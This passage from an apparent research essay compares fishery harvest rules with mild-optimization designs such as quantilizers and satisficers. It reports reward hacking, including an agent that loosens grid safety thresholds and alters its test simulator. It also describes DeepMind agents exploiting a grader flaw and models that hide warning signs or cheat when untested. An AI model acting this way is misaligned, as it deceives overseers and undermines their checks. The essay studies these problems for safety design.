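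3. Vary the pressure on each design, using several values of q for the quantilizer and several targets and search orders for the satisficer. Include a sloped harvest rule and a KL penalty for comparison.
4. Record the true score and how often any species collapses, then repeat the test with larger errors.

Any advantage quantilizers have over a maximizer should appear when a few unusual fishing plans cause most of the harm to the predator. If nearly every high-catch plan starves the predator, quantilizers should do little better than a maximizer.

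Nobody seems to have published a comparison of harvest rules and mild optimization. In *Several Consequences of Optimality* (2023), simulated agents that insisted on the best solution consumed 30% more of a resource than agents satisfied with 90% of the best. Accepting 90% resembles satisficing, but the result doesn't show what happens when the objective is wrong. *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models* (Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal, 2013) applies information-gap theory, which favours choices that would still meet a set standard if the model were badly wrong.

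Researchers could run the same test on language models. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), several models share a lake, and if the stock falls below a threshold, the fishery closes and all later rewards are zero. Researchers would have to give every design the same instructions, because wording can matter more than the decision rule. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did raised the survival rate of Llama-3-70B's fishery by 100 percentage points.

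## Where does the comparison with fisheries break down?

P*, the accepted probability that a catch exceeds the overfishing limit, and a quantilizer's q are the closest parallel between the two fields, and also the most misleading. Both are fractions that someone chooses in advance to control risk, but lowering P* reduces the risk while lowering q increases it. Anyone who learned about P* first might therefore mistake a low q for the cautious setting.

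### P* and q

P* specifies a percentile of an uncertain limit on one quantity, the year's catch. The fraction q limits how far a choice among many actions can depart from a base distribution, because no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. The table shows what happens as P* or q falls. The catches are for a stock with an estimated overfishing limit of 100 tonnes and a σ of 0.36, and the last column assumes that hidden harm is never negative.

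| Value of P* or q | Allowed catch at this P* (tonnes) | Largest factor by which this q can multiply expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 91 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 100 |

Lowering P* toward zero closes the fishery, but lowering q toward zero turns the quantilizer into a maximizer. Carey calls q the "leniency", a helpful name because an agent with less leniency accepts only the very highest scores. Some fishery councils choose a lower P* for stocks they know little about. A designer who did the same with q would make the agent optimize hardest where the proxy was least understood.

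So the rule of thumb reverses, but a designer can restore it by stating the risk as a council does, as an acceptable probability of disaster, a, which behaves like P*. If the base distribution leads to a disaster with probability b, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most b/q, so q must be at least b/a. If b is 1 in 1,000 and a is 1%, q can't go below 0.1. If the designer becomes more cautious and accepts only 0.5%, the minimum q rises to 0.2.

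b is harder to estimate than σ. Ralston and colleagues could estimate σ for unassessed fish from well-studied species, which is reasonable if errors about one species resemble errors about another. But an agent that writes code and an agent that trades shares may have little in common, and there are no past cases to pool for a disaster that has never happened.

Ralston and colleagues also note that assessments of poorly studied species often report less uncertainty than assessments of well-studied ones, because analysts have to fix more of the values in advance. An AI designer who assumes a lot and tests little could get a reassuringly small b in the same way.

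### Which way is safer?

A manager who doesn't know the right quota still knows that it is safer to set it too low than too high. Cook and Heath, in *Population trends of bycatch species*, report that all five of the target species they examined (cod, haddock, whiting, plaice and sole) improved at lower fishing rates. Less fishing isn't always safer for the whole ecosystem, because sparing a predator can leave fewer of the fish it eats, and boats that leave one stock may move to another. For the stock under the quota, though, less fishing removes one source of danger and adds hardly any.

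An AI agent's plans have no such order. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

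Suppose the designer applies a 20% margin, asking the agent to prevent 40 outages a year when it could prevent 50. The agent can reach 40 by improving the equipment's software or by loosening slightly fewer thresholds, and the lower target gives it no reason to prefer the first plan. It might even loosen the most important threshold. A 20% lower fishing rate leaves more fish in the water, but the agent's score has no fixed relation to the danger, so a 20% lower target may not reduce it.

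Doing less can also cause harm. An agent that moves a customer database to a new server and stops at 80% may leave the company with two incomplete databases. Designers of mild optimizers can't assume that inaction is the safest option, as fishery managers nearly can.

They can create a direction, however, by measuring distance from a trusted policy. At zero distance, the system behaves as the trusted policy does, and the quantilizer's bound caps expected harm at every greater distance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a reason to think the starting point can be safe even without much trust. An agent that acted at random on the grid's software would probably cause only minor disruptions, because even getting a code change accepted takes competence.

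A plan's distance from the trusted policy still doesn't show how dangerous the plan is. An agent that names its files in a very unusual way may be as far from that policy as one that loosens a safety threshold. The fisheries lesson is therefore weaker here. Holding back lowers the upper bound on harm, but a designer who holds back somewhat can't be sure that the actual harm will be smaller.

### Errors that a search selects

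A fishing quota is based on a stock assessment that may be too high or too low by chance, whereas an AI that searches over many plans tends to select those whose estimated value is too high.

Suppose a manager has 100 identical stocks, may fish only one, and picks the one with the highest estimated limit. With σ at 0.36, that estimate would typically be about 2.5 times the true limit. After a 9% cut, the allowed catch would still be more than twice the limit. With 10,000 stocks, the estimate would typically be about four times the true limit. The extra error comes entirely from choosing the highest estimate, since each assessment is as accurate as before.

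A percentage cut has another weakness when there are many options. A fishery manager sets the catch from the estimate, so taking 9% off the limit takes 9% off the catch. But if an agent chooses between plans by ranking them, cutting every estimate by the same percentage leaves its choice unchanged. Subtracting a margin from the estimate, the simplest lesson from fisheries, therefore has no effect here, and designers have to restrain the search in some other way.

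AI designers also face a longer list of possible failures. A fishery manager knows in advance that the main one is overfishing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts that a designer can usually correct a reward to rule out any particular failure once someone has identified it. But there are too many possible failures to list beforehand, and a capable search may find one that nobody thought of.

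But selection happens in fisheries too. Officials sometimes have several scientific figures to choose from, as the four governments did when they set the 2026 mackerel quota, and they have an interest in choosing the highest. With σ at 0.36, an official who always followed the higher of two independent estimates would typically overstate the limit by about 22%, which is more than enough to cancel an ordinary safety margin such as a 9% cut. So the difference between fisheries and AI is one of degree.

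### When the fleet or the model changes the evidence

Fish do not react to being counted, although their movements can mislead the people counting them. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that northern cod moved south in the early 1990s. Densities there reached four times their 1980s level, and every survey and fishery index rose in the south while the stock declined in the north. Someone who looked only at the southern data would have thought the stock was booming. The cod were not moving in order to create that impression, and a survey of the whole area could correct it.

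Fishing fleets have an interest in what managers believe. In 2005, British and Irish authorities checked vessel landings and fish factories' records for Northeast Atlantic mackerel, which fourteen European nations were fishing. According to *Can we estimate the catch of NE Atlantic Mackerel?*, undeclared landings in the UK alone came to between 8% and 10% of the total quota for all countries, about the size of a typical scientific margin.

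The full amount may have been far larger. *Investigating agreement between different data sources using Bayesian state-space model* (2010) found that the different data on the stock could be reconciled only if true landings and discards had been 1.7 to 3.6 times the recorded catch. This range is inferred from a model, so errors elsewhere in the data could explain part of the gap. The factory records are more direct evidence, but they cover a smaller amount.

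Fleets can also weaken a limit without breaking any rule. *Technological development in fisheries management* estimates that better electronics, gear and engines make vessels 3.2% more efficient at catching fish each year, and notes that managers often ignore this. According to the University of British Columbia, Palomares and Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies and put the increase at about 2% a year. The university says managers miss the increase because they tend to count boats and crews, and those numbers may not change.

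Suppose a manager holds the Schaefer stock's fishing rate at 0.16, a fifth below F-MSY, by limiting the number of boats. If new equipment makes the boats 3.2% more efficient each year, the true rate reaches F-MSY (0.2) after seven years. At 2% a year, that takes eleven years. A quota in tonnes would prevent this, but only if the stock estimate doesn't rely on catch rates that the new equipment has inflated.

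Fishing crews may also behave differently when someone is watching. *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* explains that managers place observers on some trips to measure how many fish the crew throws back. If crews change their habits on those trips, the sample doesn't represent unobserved trips, which can bias catch monitoring and stock assessments.

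A trained AI model can distort the evidence more thoroughly than a fishing fleet can, because training changes the model in whatever way improves the measure, and the model produces much of the evidence about its own conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training penalty at Google that reduced the shortcuts a model reported taking, but it does not show that the model took fewer.

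AI agents can also spread a trick much faster than boats can install new equipment. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded their answers, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated.

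One lesson from harvest rules can reverse when applied to AI. A sloped rule tightens restraint when a warning sign appears, and it works because a small stock can't make itself look large to avoid a lower quota. If developers penalize a model in training whenever it shows a warning sign, the model may stop showing the sign but otherwise behave as before. Developers can reduce this risk by using the sign to decide whether to stop or limit a system, and keeping it out of the reward. Some risk remains, because developers who keep only the versions without warning signs also select for versions that hide them.

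People have improved their measurements in both fields, which is some reason for optimism. *Mackerel misreporting in the past and its influence on recent assessment* treats the catch data after 2006 as reliable, which suggests that the inspections and what followed them had an effect. AP's *Feds try to improve fishing data with new monitoring rules* (2023) describes new US rules meant to improve data on haddock, flounder and similar fish in the Northeast, although fishermen have long complained about the cost of monitoring.

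In the DeepMind experiment, a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, and fewer than that exploited the flaw. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might cheat more when it isn't.

### Mistakes that next year's survey can't correct

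Fishery managers usually get another chance after a mistake. Suppose the Schaefer stock is at 500 tonnes, and a bad estimate leads the manager to allow a catch of 200 tonnes in one year instead of 100. The stock falls to 400 tonnes but doesn't collapse. If the next survey reveals the mistake and the manager returns to a harvest rate of 0.2, the stock is back above 450 tonnes four years later.

A P* of 0.40 is tolerable only because managers can correct most mistakes of this kind. If exceeding the limit even once destroyed the stock for good, and each year's error were independent, a fishery with a P* of 0.40 would have a 0.6% chance of surviving ten years. To keep the ten-year risk down to 5%, the council would need a P* of about 0.005. With σ at 0.36, it would have to cut the catch by 60%, compared with 9% under the present formula.

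Fishery councils chose their margins for errors that they expected to correct. An AI system might cause irreversible harm, and then its designers couldn't choose a better margin after the first one failed. This strengthens the case for restraint but makes fisheries a poor guide to how much restraint is enough.

Overfishing can do more damage in real fisheries than in the Schaefer example. The northern cod moratorium lasted 32 years. *Marine fish population collapses* cites cod declines of up to 99.9% in some areas since the early 1960s and more than 55 marine fish species that have disappeared from parts of their range.

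Closing a fishery may not be enough, because fish also die from other causes. Sale cites Canadian government analyses in which the natural mortality of northern cod rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.74 in 2017, 25 years after the moratorium began. At the higher rate, about half of the fish would die within a year even if nobody caught any.

Regular surveys don't guarantee a correction either. In a 2021 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada found that the spawning stock of Canadian mackerel had been in the critical zone since 2011 and had reached its lowest recorded level in 2020. Managers had had ten years of warnings about the stock, but the fishing rate was still above the reference point.

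Most AI mistakes so far have been easier to undo than the collapse of a fish stock. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, and that changing the objective typically fixes them. Unlike a fishery manager, a developer can try an agent on a copy of the data, see the result in minutes and restore the original if something goes wrong.

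The more useful distinction may therefore be between tasks. If an agent edits documents that are fully backed up, its designer can start with a moderate restraint and adjust it, learning faster than a fishery council can. An agent that controls a power grid needs a much stricter limit from the start. It is hard to tell which kind of task an agent has, because an agent with broad access can turn a harmless task into a dangerous one.

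### Who enforces restraint, and what rivals do

A regulator imposes quotas on fleets, most of which would like to catch more. Mild optimization is built into the agent itself, usually by the company that profits from the agent's performance. It is as if each fleet assessed the stock, chose its own safety margin and built the limit into its nets.

Voluntary promises have proved unreliable even when they are easy to keep. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. This apparently broke commitments the company had made to governments, including one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind replied that the model had been tested before release.

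Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert criticized as meagre. Fortune reported at the time that other companies also seemed to be retreating. OpenAI, for instance, published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A company that skips a report may still have tested its model carefully. But a promise to sell a less capable agent would cost far more to keep than a promise to publish a document, so companies would be more tempted to break it.

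Competition adds to that temptation in both fields, though it works differently in each. Suppose two fleets share the Schaefer stock. If each fishes at a rate of 0.1, each catches 50 tonnes a year. If one raises its rate to 0.15, the stock settles at 375 tonnes, and that fleet catches 56 tonnes while the other catches 37.5. If both keep adjusting to each other, each ends up fishing at a rate of 0.133 and catching 44 tonnes, less than when both held back.

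A safety margin also loses some of its effect when only one fleet adopts it. In this example, whenever one fleet lowers its rate, the other profits most by raising its own by half as much. This offsets half of the first fleet's reduction, and the rival takes part of the catch that the first fleet gave up.

AI companies don't draw on a shared stock in this way. If optimizing an agent too hard gives its users worse answers, a company that holds back has a better product, whatever its rivals do. Early stopping and KL penalties are common partly because they benefit the company that uses them. The fishery problem returns when the harm falls on other people. A company that restrains its agent to protect the public bears the burden alone, and the public is still exposed to the agents of every competitor that doesn't. Fisheries lessons about agreements and enforcement therefore matter much more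 for these harms than for harms to a company's own users.

Outside regulators have a mixed record as well. *Iron triangles and subsidies* (Hentati-Sundberg, Fryers Hellquist and Duit, 2019), a study of the Swedish government's role in commercial fishing, starts from the fact that many natural resources have collapsed despite rigorous management. An "iron triangle" is a close alliance between an industry, the agency that oversees it and the politicians who fund both. A similar alliance could form in AI regulation, especially if only the companies have the expertise to judge their systems.

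Regulation seems to have helped in some places. Mongabay's *Twice as many fishing vessels now, but it's harder to catch fish* (2019) reports that the catch per unit of fishing effort rose somewhat in Europe and North America between 2000 and 2015, possibly because of effective management. It fell sharply in Southeast Asia, the Indian subcontinent and Latin America. Ray Hilborn concludes in the article that governments can reduce fishing effort, since some have, and that most of the others need to.

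A limit inside an agent has one advantage over a quota: it applies to every decision the agent makes, in every copy, without an observer, and it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation if the design works as intended. But someone still has to check that the company hasn't loosened the limit. An inspector can weigh the fish landed in violation of a quota, but a company that changed q from 0.1 to 0.01 would alter one number in its software, and customers would mostly notice that the agent did its job better.
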